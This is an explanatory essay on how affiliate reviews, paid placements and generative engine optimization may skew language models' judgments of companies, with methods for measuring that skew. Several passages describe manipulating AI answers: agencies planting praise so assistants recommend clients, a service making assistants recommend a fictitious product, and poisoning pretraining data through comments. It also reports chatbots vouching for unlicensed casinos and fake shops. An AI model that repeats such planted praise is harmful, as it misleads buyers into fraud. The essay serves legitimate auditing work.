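# Paid reassurance on the web and what language models believe about companies

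## What reassurance content is and how it reaches a language model

Reassurance content is published text that vouches for a company or product and whose publisher gains if the reader believes it. Examples include product reviews with commission links, sponsored articles and many "best of" lists. People have long found such text through search engines, and it now also reaches them through assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers train the language models behind these assistants on large amounts of web text, and the assistants also look up web pages before they answer. Someone who asks an assistant whether a company is trustworthy may therefore get an answer based partly on pages whose publishers profit when readers trust the company. This does not show that models rate companies too highly, because a model might give such pages little weight, or the companies might deserve the praise.

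### Who pays, and for what

The simplest arrangement is affiliate marketing, in which a seller gives each affiliate a personal link and pays a commission when a reader buys through it. Fortune (2024) explained that a site full of these links can earn its owner a lot of money if it reaches the top of Google's results. Site owners are therefore interested in search engine optimization (SEO), which means shaping pages so that search engines rank them higher.

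Commissions are high for digital products, which cost almost nothing to copy. In *Affiliate Partner Command Center*, a brief for affiliates ahead of a June 2026 software launch, the vendor offered a 50 percent commission on everything it sold, announced contests for the opening and closing days, and planned to raise the price every six hours. Terms like these give affiliates good reason to publish a favorable page early.

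Established publishers also earn part of their income from commissions. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Choice on the Internet* relays an argument from the editors of HouseFresh, a product-review site, that media companies need affiliate revenue to make up for falling advertising revenue, so they recommend products they never tested. Consumer Reports and HouseFresh compete with those companies for readers, so neither is a disinterested source.

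A content farm is a site or group of accounts that seeks the same income at a lower cost per page. It mass-produces pages to attract search traffic or, more recently, citations in AI answers. Language models have lowered the cost further. According to *SlopShape* (2026), a paper on recognizing machine-written company blogs, AI-generated text makes up a larger share of the commercial web than of any other part of the web.

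Other publishers get paid before any reader buys. A placement is an article published to promote a paying client. Agencies now sell placements as part of generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of shaping or placing pages so that AI answers cite them or name a client. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced 1,985 accounts in one Chinese network of this kind and described how it works. The client pays a vendor, which writes articles and publishes them through accounts it controls on content platforms from which AI assistants retrieve pages. A typical title is a buyer's question, such as which brand of liver-support tablets is best, and the article ranks several brands with the client first.

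English-language agencies sell something similar. *The paid brand mention problem in GEO*, a Search Engine Land article by Gaetano DiNardi, a marketing consultant who has audited GEO vendors, shows one agency's offer of $250 to the publisher for adding the client's name to a page, on top of the agency's regular fee. PPC Land (2026), summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the agency First Page Sage plants praise for a client on at least ten websites, most of which belong to its other clients. The agency puts the phrase "highest-rated for sciatica" on various company blogs to make a hot tub the first answer to a question about sciatica. Its chief executive told the Journal that this works. DiNardi, who also sells marketing advice, sees no substantial evidence that paying for a mention on a page that assistants already cite makes them name the brand more often.

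A company can also skip the middleman and write a self-ranking list, a "best of" article that ranks the publisher's own product first. Digital Elevator's *The 10 Best AI SEO Agencies in 2026*, for example, ranks Digital Elevator first.

### A specimen: "Scam or Legit?"

*WebinarClonesAI Scam or Legit?*, a short web article dated 3 May 2026, reviews a software package of ready-made online sales presentations. Five stars appear under the title, followed by a notice that the publisher may earn a commission and then the verdict that the product "is NOT a scam." The investigation comes after the verdict. It checks whether the product works, whether there are success stories, whether support replies, whether the seller honors refunds, and whether the claims are realistic. The product passes all five checks.

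The page, which ends with a special offer, gives little evidence for its claims. The anonymous author reports searching forums, Facebook groups and YouTube but links to no thread and quotes no user. The author says genuine reviews differ from fake ones by including specifics, such as conversion rates and income figures, but gives none. Later, the page lists reasons why some people call the product a scam. One is that affiliates write many of the reviews, "including this site." The others are unrealistic expectations, rumors from competitors and frustrated beginners.

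The "Scam or Legit?" article is dated nine days before the product went on sale, yet it reports "numerous testimonials" from customers who had received refunds. *WebinarClonesAI Review*, another affiliate's page, and the sign-up page for a free WebinarClonesAI training session both give the launch date as 12 May 2026. There may be an innocent explanation, such as early test customers or a wrong date on the page, and none of this means the product is a scam. But the publisher would probably have printed the same verdict about a worse product, so readers learn very little from it.

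The affiliate's title matters because it is almost exactly what a careful buyer would search for. The US consumer regulator, the FTC (Federal Trade Commission), advises buyers to search for a company's name plus the word "complaint" or "scam" and see what other people report. The tactic is familiar to ClickBank, a large affiliate network, whose *Tips for New Affiliates* advises against advertisements of the form "Is Product X a scam?" because they plant doubt and many sellers object to the association. A seller can ask ClickBank to ban an affiliate who runs such an advertisement from promoting its product.

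Such pages nearly always end in a yes, mostly because a warning earns no commission. The other affiliate's page gives a price of $37 and a commission of 50 percent, or $18.50 per sale. If a thousand people read a favorable review and twenty of them buy, its publisher earns $370. An unfavorable review takes the same work and earns nothing. On a network with rules like ClickBank's, an affiliate who annoys the seller may also lose the right to promote the product.

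The second reason would hold even if every affiliate were sincere. An affiliate who tries a product and dislikes it can promote another one and publish nothing about the first, whereas an unpaid reviewer might have posted a complaint. Favorable pages therefore accumulate. The second affiliate rates WebinarClonesAI 9.2 out of 10, and a third page, *WebinarClonesAI Reviews*, gives it 9.5. Anyone counting opinions would find three reviewers in agreement, though the same commission offer may well have prompted all three reviews.

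The lean toward praise has limits. An affiliate can criticize one product to sell another that pays a higher commission, and the FTC warns of dishonest competitors who post fake negative reviews. A site that depends on returning readers may also lose them if it recommends bad products. Still, the publisher of a page about a single product with a "buy" link at the bottom has an incentive to praise that product.

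### Affiliate pages in ordinary search results

Search engines had this problem before AI assistants did. For *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) collected the top 20 results for 7,392 queries like "best headphones" and "best anvils" about every two weeks for most of a year, until September 2023. They found affiliate links on 29 percent of the pages from Google (which they reached through a privacy service called Startpage), 42 percent of those from Bing and 41 percent of those from DuckDuckGo, compared with 2.35 percent of pages in a broad crawl of popular web pages.

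The last comparison is not quite fair, because people searching for the best headphones want reviews, and affiliate links appear mostly in reviews. A better baseline is ChatNoir, a plain keyword search engine that the researchers ran over the same crawl with the same queries. It returned affiliate pages 18 percent of the time. A real gap remains, partly because ChatNoir found fewer reviews of any kind. Pages nearer the top of the commercial results also had more affiliate links on average and simpler, more repetitive text. These are averages over all pages at a given rank, and they predict little about any one page.

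The researchers also sorted the most common sites by hand. They disagreed in seven cases over whether a site was a magazine or a review farm, and in five over whether it was a review farm or spam. They counted the New York Times' Wirecutter, a product-testing site, among the authentic reviewers. Google's ranking updates pushed spam sites out of the results for a while, but affiliate pages then gradually returned. Google told Fast Company that the study looked "narrowly at product review content". That is a fair objection to the paper's title, but product reviews are the relevant pages when someone asks what to buy.

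Several things have changed since then. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) used later crawls covering five more Google updates and found that they had little effect on the average quality of the sites returned, though its queries were not about products. In March 2024, Google also introduced a rule against placing third-party content on a well-known site to benefit from that site's search ranking, and it widened the rule that November. Publishers complained that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are ordinary sources of income for news organizations, and the European Commission opened a case. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google stopped applying manual demotions under this rule for users in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein from 30 August 2026. The same page can now rank differently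 in Paris and New York, which matters to anyone trying to reproduce what an assistant found.

In May 2026 Google also rewrote its definition of spam to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, Gizmodo reported. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes the change as a clarification of existing policy. Google does not forbid affiliate links in its spam policies, but it objects to "thin" affiliate pages, which copy the merchant's descriptions and add nothing. It counts original reviews and rigorous testing as signs of a good affiliate site.

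### Two routes into a model

Reassurance content can affect a model's judgment through training. Developers collect a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and train the model to predict each next word from the words before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the right words more likely. Further training then turns this predictor into an assistant. If the training text often puts a company's name next to "legit" and "highly rated", the model becomes more likely to describe the company that way, without storing a list of facts and their sources.

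Consumer Reports argues that fake reviews copied across many sites become more ingrained in a model for this reason. The argument is plausible, but Consumer Reports offers no measurements. Developers also filter their training text, so a page's presence on the web does not prove that a model learned from it. A trained-in belief is a judgment that a model gives from its training, with web search switched off.

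The other route begins when somebody asks an assistant a question. The assistant turns the question into one or more searches, retrieves a set of pages, and gives the model text from them along with the question. The model then writes a single answer that cites some of the pages. Its weights do not change. As Tang and colleagues point out, the answer therefore depends on which pages the assistant retrieves. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal, according to PPC Land, that ChatGPT uses its own index of the web and outside search technology such as Bing, while Google said that the AI features in its search engine rely on its core ranking systems. A page that ranks higher in ordinary search because of SEO can therefore reach AI answers too. A judgment that a model gives after reading freshly retrieved pages is a search-time belief.

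Reassurance content can reach an assistant faster through search than through training. A model whose training text ends before the spring of 2026 cannot have learned anything about WebinarClonesAI in particular from that text, but an assistant could find the "Scam or Legit?" page as soon as a search index included it. Tang and colleagues cite a Chinese television broadcast of March 2026 in which a GEO service got major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. Answers about new and obscure companies are the easiest to influence. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the Journal that a model is easier to sway on subjects about which it has less information. A data void is a question on which so little reliable text exists that a few pages can supply the whole answer.

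The routes also mix, because an assistant that searches the web still interprets the retrieved pages with a model shaped by training. One testable conjecture is that training could teach a model something beyond praise for particular companies. After training on thousands of "scam or legit?" articles, a model could learn that the answer is usually "legit" and apply that pattern to companies absent from its training data.

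### Belief, skew and error

"Belief" here means a stable pattern of answers, with no claim about the model's inner states. A model believes a company is trustworthy if it rates the company that way when asked ten times in ten different wordings, but not if the rating changes with the wording.

Skew is the difference between a model's judgment of a company and the judgment it would give without the reassurance content:

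*skew = judgment with the content − judgment without it*

Error is a separate matter. It is the difference between the model's judgment of a company and the judgment the company deserves. Three imaginary companies, with trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 100, show how the two can differ.

| Company | Deserved | Judgment without the content | Judgment with the content | Skew | Error with the content |
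|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 55 | 70 | +15 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 60 | +20 | +20 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 70 | 0 | +20 |

Company A is honest but little known, and paid praise leads the model to the right answer. Aleyda Solis, who runs a search agency, complained that the Journal's article left out this case, in which a brand uses optimization to appear in answers where it deserves to appear. Paid praise makes the model trust company B too much. The model also trusts company C too much, but for another reason, so removing every affiliate page would not help. To show that paid reassurance makes models trust a company more than they should, an investigator needs to find both a positive skew and a final judgment that is too high.

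The word "without" in the definition is hard to apply. For search-time beliefs, an investigator can delete the promotional pages and ask the model again, but has to decide whether to replace them. If they aren't replaced, the model also loses any true information they held, such as the price or the length of the guarantee, and that loss may explain part of the change in its answer. Replacing them with the next pages from the search results avoids this problem but may bring in more promotional pages. For trained-in beliefs, the clean comparison would be with a second model trained on the same text minus the reassurance, but no outsider can build one for the large commercial assistants.

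## Measuring whether a model trusts a company too much

Anyone can ask a commercial model about companies and compare its answers with how much trust those companies deserve. The comparison requires a stable measure of the model's judgment and a standard to compare it with, but many published tests have only one of the two.

### Choosing the question

A tester might ask a model whether a regulator has penalized a company, whether the company is safe, or whether the model would recommend it. The question about penalties is the easiest to score, because anyone can look up the answer. But it tests knowledge more than trust, because a model may recommend a company even when it can report the fine, or advise caution when it can't.

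"Would you recommend it?" is closer to a buying decision, but the model may recommend a mediocre company because its rivals are worse. A worried customer would type "Is it safe?", but the answer is often a paragraph with points on both sides, so somebody has to turn it into a score. The tester can also ask for a trust rating from 0 to 100. Ratings are easy to average, but they may not match the advice the model gives in words.

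It seems best to ask several of these questions and report the results separately, since a model's answers to one may not carry over to another. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), for example, the brand a model named first for a category made up 89 percent of its answers when it had to name a brand but only 31 percent of its final picks. The effect of asking about trust is less clear. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) compared types of question across 250 queries and found that questions about trust brought up the sampled brands about as often as direct questions did (odds ratio 0.99, 95 percent interval 0.75 to 1.30). That result covers only whether an answer names a brand, and testing trust also requires measuring how favorably the answer describes it.

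Another way to measure trust is to let the model spend money. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test in which nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times. They bought an obviously fake deal 37 percent of the time, and only Claude Opus never did. A purchase is stronger evidence of trust than a polite sentence, although an agent may also buy because it never considered whether to trust the seller.

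### Search off, then search on

With web search off, a model's answers reveal the beliefs it acquired in training. For example, *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) disabled search and all other retrieval tools on six models, and sent every prompt as a separate request so that no earlier conversation could influence the answer.

The tester then repeats the same questions with search on, and has to check that the assistant searched. In a spot check for *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Claude Opus 5.5 had web search available for questions about 42 product categories and used it for none of them. A tester who didn't check would have wrongly recorded those answers as based on search. For each answer, the log should show whether a search ran, which pages it returned, the date, the country and the exact model.

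The difference between a model's answers with and without search does not measure how much affiliate reviews skew them. A search can also bring in regulators' notices and news reports, so the model's trust in a company may fall even if the reviews are pushing it up.

### Wording and repetition

Small changes in wording can change an answer a lot. For *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), Jack, Lehman and colleagues, who work at a company called Unusual, wrote about five variants of each of about 20 buying questions, such as a request for the best customer-management software. Some variants kept the meaning ("top" instead of "best"), and others narrowed it, for instance to a country or to small startups. The researchers asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic each variant 20 times with web search on, about 6,000 runs in all. In another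 6,000 runs, they repeated 50 questions word for word.

They compared the recommended brands with the Jaccard index, which is the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share two brands contain eight different brands, so their index is 2/8, or 0.25. The last column below converts each average index into the number of brands that two lists of five would share.

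| What changed between the two answers | Jaccard index | Brands shared by two lists of five |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 to 0.61 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| The developer of the model | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| The wording, with the same meaning | 0.29 | 2.2 |
| The wording, with a narrower meaning | 0.14 | 1.2 |

Changing "best" to "top" altered the list about as much as switching to another developer's model. The exact size of the gap between repeated and reworded questions is uncertain, because they came from different sets and the researchers collected the baseline data on a single day. But the gap is too large to dismiss, since the 95 percent interval for rewordings with the same meaning is 0.22 to 0.36, well below the range for exact repeats. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference.

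This is a good reason not to measure trust by counting how often a company appears in "best of" answers. These questions have many acceptable answers, so a company can drop off the list without the model rating it any lower. Answers about a named company should be steadier, since the model doesn't also have to choose which company to discuss, but Jack and colleagues did not test such questions. They argue that adding more prompts is unlikely to fix the problems with counting brand mentions and that the field needs a different unit of measurement.

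Rewordings also need checking, because some turn out to be different questions. In *Where AI recommendations actually come from* (2026), the marketing agency Fractl reports asking Claude Haiku eight times for twelve companies offering "frontend deployment platforms" and eight times for twelve offering "web hosting software". Vercel appeared in all eight answers to the first request and in none to the second. Fractl treats the phrases as equally reasonable, but a web developer would probably say they describe different products. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) at first described each simulated buyer's queries as rewordings of one need, but its pilot showed that two queries from one buyer shared no more words than two queries from different buyers.

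A reasonable start would be to word the same question about a company in ten ways and have a second person confirm that they mean the same thing. Some wordings should imply distrust ("Should I be worried about this company?"), because a model that tends to agree with whatever a question implies would look trusting if every wording implied trust.

Each wording then needs several runs. Stark (2026), in *AI chatbots might direct you to ghost store scams*, describes trying to confirm an example from the security company Norton in which a chatbot sent a shopper to a fake store. The same query did not bring up that store, but repeated tries turned up another that looked fake. A single run could therefore have suggested either that the chatbot recommends fake stores or that it doesn't. Market researchers at SparkToro and Gumshoe.ai also got widely varying brand lists when they repeated prompts,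 according to Communicate Online's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools*.

Asking the same question repeatedly can also distinguish a stable mistake from a slip. The startup Product.ai asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 shopping questions five times each. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that 86 percent of the questions produced a recurring factual conflict. Product.ai sells checks of product claims, and a wrong price is not the same as misplaced trust, but the design is worth copying.

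The number of runs needed depends on the precision wanted. Jack and colleagues calculate that if a model recommends a company in about half of its answers, 30 runs of one wording estimate the true rate only to within about 17 percentage points either way. Testing more than one assistant is also worthwhile, because a result for one developer's models may not hold for another's. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), recommendations from OpenAI and Anthropic models overlapped with an average Jaccard index of about 0.35 in each of four batches of prompts.

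### Scoring the answers

A simple scale for written answers has four grades: the model recommends the company, mentions it without comment, warns against it, or declines to answer. Refusals need their own grade because they can dominate the score. *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reports that assistants asked about the agency declined to answer 31 percent of the time but were mostly right when they did answer. Counting refusals as errors would have capped their score at 69 percent.

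Testers often use other models to grade thousands of answers. Jack and colleagues used two models from different developers and counted a brand as recommended only if both judged that it was. The two models' lists of recommended brands for the same answer had an average Jaccard index of only about 0.66, so using a single judge would have added a good deal of noise. Human graders should check a sample, and testers should hide from every grader, human or model, which companies are heavily promoted.

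### Companies with a public record

A stable answer can still be wrong, and the most direct check is against an official record such as a court judgment, a fine or a list of licensed firms. Gambling suits this approach because a casino either has a license in the customer's country or does not.

In *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*, Peigné and Portocarrero (2026) describe a two-week test of seven chatbots in ten European countries for the journalism group Investigate Europe. In three quarters of the replies, the chatbots recommended unlicensed gambling sites, with descriptions such as "secure and fast". But many of the prompts invited such recommendations. Gamstop is the British scheme through which people can block their own access to gambling, so someone who asks for the top casinos outside Gamstop is asking for casinos beyond the regulator's reach, and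 a chatbot that names some has not necessarily misjudged them. The replies to plainer questions are better evidence of misplaced trust. Asked in Greece for casinos with good bonuses and fast payouts, ChatGPT praised ten, all of them on the Greek regulator's blacklist.

A Dutch study from August and September 2026 included neutral questions from the start. Researchers at XY Legal Solutions asked ten assistants consumer questions in Dutch, and every assistant named at least one unlicensed operator (Evans, 2026, *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved*). The KSA is the Dutch gambling regulator. The study's strongest result is that three of the ten listed unlicensed casinos as legal, which is a clear factual error (Tupikova, 2026, *Dutch Study Finds All 10 AI Assistants Named Unlicensed Casinos*).

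The finding that all ten assistants named an unlicensed casino at least once sounds worse than it is, because the researchers asked each assistant nine questions. An assistant that named such a casino in only a quarter of its answers would still have about a 92 percent chance of doing so at least once in nine independent tries (1 − 0.75⁹). The share of answers that name an unlicensed casino would be more informative. The organization behind a quality mark for gambling affiliates published the study, and it has some interest in the result because affiliates compete with chatbots for readers.

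The right answer can also depend on where the customer lives. *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) used Texas law as its standard. Betting on an election is a crime in Texas and illegal in 31 other states, yet all the leading chatbots gave direct links to prediction markets where users could place such bets. A tester therefore has to specify the user's location before deciding whether an answer is wrong.

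The same method would work for investment firms, because financial regulators publish warnings about unauthorized ones. For food supplements, it could use regulators' warning letters. The nearest test seems to be one by the British consumer group Which?, which asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, health and diet, law, and consumer rights, and had its own experts assess the answers. It found frequent mistakes and some risky advice. But it scored the general quality of advice, so it gives no comparable rate for how often a tool vouches for a bad firm.

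None of these tests can identify the cause. Paulo Dimas of the Center for Responsible AI, a Portuguese research organization, told Investigate Europe that illegal casinos flood the web with promotional pages and that models pick up their marketing language. This explanation is plausible, but Investigate Europe did not test it, and a chatbot that never checks licenses would give many of the same answers even without such marketing.

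A clean record is also weaker evidence than a bad one. A regulator may never have looked at a small company, while a large company may have been fined only because it has millions of customers. The test set should also include companies that deserve trust, since a model that warns against every casino would make no mistakes on a list of illegal ones.

### Fake shops

Audits of shopping answers check whether a web shop is what it pretends to be, which is another fairly clear standard. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, put the same questions about 151 brands to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in two rounds in September 2026 and collected 6,795 answers. The brands ranged from small labels to Lululemon and Birkenstock. Podqi asked for the top websites for buying a brand,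 whether the brand ships abroad, and what its regional sites are. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) includes some of the questions.

Risky sites appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's, or about 9 percent overall. Of the answers with a risky site, 57 percent recommended it as a place to shop, 34 percent gave the link without comment, and only 9 percent warned the shopper away. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24 percent of its answers with a risky site. Overall, then, about 5 percent of all answers recommended a risky site, which is probably the best single measure of misplaced trust in this audit. The more widely reported figure, the 9 percent of answers that included a risky site, also counts answers that warned the user.

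Podqi's broad definition of "risky" covers shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses, which are harmless until a scammer buys them. The security firm Netcraft used a narrower definition when it asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7 percent of 2,905 responses. The two firms asked different questions, so their results cannot show how much of the difference comes from the definition. Both sell protection against this kind of fraud.

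The details of Podqi's audit fit the idea of a data void. Antipov reports that risky links came up about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones, and that 16 percent of answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery contained them. Some chatbots invented regional shops for brands that have none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12 percent in the first round to 7 percent in the second, so a figure from one week may be out of date within a month. Podqi wrote its questions in advance, so the audit does not show how many real shoppers saw these links or lost money.

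In June 2026, Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, reported that ChatGPT's shopping results included links to clones of two British retailers' websites, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm (TechSpot's *PSA*, 2026). The clones offered discounts of up to 80 percent, took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January and no longer had an official website, so its clones had no genuine site to compete with. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone may have "poisoned" the model with misleading text. According to TechStory, OpenAI replied that it had removed the sites from its search index, which suggests that the links more likely came through search. These cases show that the failure happens, but not how often.

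The owner of a fake shop copies a real company's name and design, and doesn't need to pay reviewers to vouch for the shop. A chatbot that links to the fake shop may have accurate information about the real retailer except for its web address. These audits therefore show misplaced trust, but they don't show that reassurance content caused it.

### Invented companies

People can disagree about how much trust a real company deserves. An invented company has no customers or products, so a model has no reason to recommend it. Because it also has no past, any trust in it must come from the text the tester supplies or from the sound of its name.

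An invented company's name can affect what a model says about it. Fractl invented a company called SignMos, and a model completed a sentence about it by saying that it offers electronic signature software, apparently because of the "Sign" in its name. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes a more careful way to choose names. For each type of skincare product, a model proposed 30 brand names. The experimenters dropped any name that led one of their three test models to produce specific product knowledge, which left nine. They then gave every product of a type the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews, so that only the name and a short neutral description differed.

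Fractl's main experiment, published in July 2026, tested whether models would recommend a company that does not exist. Each model received a buyer's question and six search results, each about a different brand. Five brands were real competitors, and the other was either a small real company, such as Attio, or one Fractl had invented, such as Vantreno. Fractl varied the position of that brand's result, whether it was a dull directory entry or a glowing review, and whether the instructions told the model to be skeptical. It ran the same 672 trials, including repeats, on each of nine models.

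When the instructions said only that the model could use the search results, six of the nine models recommended the invented company in 94 to 100 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 56 to 65 percent. Claude Fable 5, the newest model tested, listed it in 31 percent and left it out of the rest with an explicit warning. When the instructions said to recommend only providers that the model was confident exist, eight of the nine listed the invented company in at most 4 percent of runs, while OpenAI's gpt-oss still listed it in 78 percent. Most of these models could therefore withhold an unsupported recommendation, but did not do so by default.

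Search results made a large difference for Claude Haiku. In a separate test, Fractl asked it about twelve invented companies, and in 48 tries it never claimed to recognize one. But it was among the six models that nearly always recommended an invented company when a search result described the company.

Fractl also moved a strong review of a real company to the last of the six places. The company rose an average of 4.1 places with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.9 with GPT-5.6, compared with a dull entry in the same position. It did not rise with Claude Fable 5, and one of that model's answers included a note that the praise came from a single review-style page.

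An invented company would probably be harder to get recommended in practice than in the experiment. The question allowed eight names and Fractl supplied only six, so a model could list everything it saw. Fractl wrote the search results and did not test whether a real search engine would return such a page. Fractl also sells services and tools for getting brands into AI answers. Its second report of that month, *AI recommends whoever the rest of the web is already writing about* (2026), calls earned media and digital PR "the highest-leverage way to win AI recommendations". But Fractl discloses this interest and has published its data files, which makes its numbers easier to trust than most from this industry.

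Another weakness of testing with invented companies is that a model can pass by never recommending anything unfamiliar. Under the skeptical instructions, some of the models Fractl tested also stopped recommending real but obscure companies. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, by Ahrefs, which sells SEO software, one model never repeated a false story about an invented brand, but it never used the brand's own website either. The test should therefore include small real companies as well.

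### Matched pairs of companies

An investigator can check whether a model's trust in real companies is linked to promotion by matching each heavily promoted company with a similar one that has promoted itself much less. In a hypothetical example with 20 pairs, the two companies in each pair sell the same kind of product and have equal regulatory records. The model rates each company's trustworthiness from 0 to 100 a total of 50 times, answering ten wordings of the question five times each.

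The investigator averages the 50 ratings of each company and then subtracts within each pair, which leaves 20 differences. On average, the promoted company scores 8 points higher, and the standard deviation of the differences is 15 points. The uncertainty follows from these figures:

*standard error = 15 / √20 ≈ 3.35*

*95% interval = 8 ± 2.09 × 3.35 ≈ 8 ± 7*

The factor 2.09 comes from the t distribution, which allows for the small number of pairs. The interval runs from about 1 to 15 points, so the promoted companies seem to get higher ratings, but the true gap could be trivial or very large.

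The 20 × 50 = 1,000 ratings in each group are not independent. Fifty ratings of one company give a good estimate of how the model rates that company, but no information about the others. If one promoted company happens to be famous for its customer service, all 50 of its ratings will be high for that reason. Treating the ratings as independent would therefore make the interval too narrow. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be √(20²/1000 + 20²/1000), or about 0.9, and the interval would run from 6.2 to 9.8, a quarter of the proper width.

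For the same reason, more ratings of the same companies hardly help. The last two rows of the table assume that ratings of a single company vary with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Design and analysis | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| 20 pairs, 50 ratings per company, analyzed by pair | 1.0 to 15.0 |
| The same data, with all ratings treated as independent | 6.2 to 9.8 |
| 20 pairs, unlimited ratings per company, analyzed by pair | 1.0 to 15.0 |
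| 80 pairs, 12 ratings per company, analyzed by pair | 4.6 to 11.4 |

The design with 80 pairs needs slightly fewer ratings than the original and halves the width of the interval. Jack and colleagues dealt with the same problem by resampling whole groups of related prompts to compute their intervals, and *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* grouped its errors by query.

Even a precisely measured gap of 8 points could have causes other than promotion. Companies that spend heavily on promotion may also be larger, older or better at answering complaints, and matching companies on regulatory records removes none of these differences. The gap also doesn't show which company's score is wrong. If both companies in a pair deserve a 70 and the model gives the heavily promoted one 70 and the other 62, the error is that the less promoted company's score is too low.

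## Checking whether the belief was learned in training

If a model overrates a company when web search is switched off, the cause lies somewhere in its training. The model may have learned from thousands of affiliate reviews or from honest praise by customers. It may also have seen nothing about the company and be rating it the way it rates any unfamiliar company. An investigator has to find out what text about the company the model was trained on, and then whether that text changed its rating.

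### How promotional pages get into training data

Developers get most of their training text from web crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves copies. Developers of open models rely heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. Cleaning programs then extract the plain text, drop pages that are very short or repetitive, and remove duplicates. Many developers also use a quality filter, a small model that scores every page, and keep the pages that score highest.

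These filters score the writing, so a well-written paid page can do well. One well-known filter, FineWeb-Edu, estimates how educational a page is. Another, DCLM-fasttext, favors pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. A tidy affiliate review with headings and a list of pros and cons could score quite well on DCLM-fasttext.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) measured how both filters affect different kinds of page. The researchers had a large language model label sample pages by format, trained a small classifier to predict those labels, and ran it over 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of cleaned web text. The table gives each format's percentage of the text.

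| Format | Before quality filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Lists, such as "top 10" articles | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Spam and advertising | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Reviews posted by users | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Both filters sharply cut product pages but leave lists about as common as before. They also cut user reviews more than lists, so filtering might raise the share of paid opinion in what remains. This is only a guess, because the lists include travel tips and celebrity trivia as well as self-ranking lists, and the classifier has no category for affiliate content. It could have classified the "Scam or Legit?" page as a blog, product page or list. The best starting point for estimating affiliate content is probably Bevendorff and colleagues' finding that 2.35 percent of pages in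 a broad crawl had affiliate links, though that figure is for pages before any quality filter.

Some advertising never gets in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at the automated ads that fill slots on web pages. A browser loads these ads after the page itself, so the copy in Common Crawl contains only empty slots. Reader comments fare better. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4 percent of crawled pages. When they inserted test comments into saved copies, text extraction kept 71.9 percent of them, and about 5.5 percent of those then passed the filters:

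*0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent*

An affiliate can get text into training data more easily than a spammer, since the affiliate owns the page and the review is its main text. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that about two thirds of the brand claims they planted survived such rewriting. All these figures come from open datasets, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

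### Why more promotion need not mean more trust

Tapan Parikh's *How Language Models Learn Taste* examines in detail where models get their brand recommendations. Its results do not fit well with the idea that the more a company promotes itself, the more praise enters a model's training data and the more the model trusts the company.

Parikh, a researcher at Cornell Tech, asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. In four versions of the question, the models had to name a brand, choose one, recommend one, or recommend several and then say which they would pick. The second column counts the categories in which the most common answer across all models differed from the most common answer when they were asked to name a brand. The third shows how often a model gave the brand it usually gave when asked to name one.

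| Question | Categories with a new top brand | Answers matching the model's own named brand |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 0 of 42 | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick one | 26 of 42 | 31% |

The named brands were mostly market leaders, and the models switched away from them together, from Nike to Brooks, from Chrome to Firefox, and from Chase to Ally Bank. The models could still recall the leaders, which appeared in 83 percent of their recommendation lists. If the amount of text about a brand determined the answer, Nike should have been the answer to both questions.

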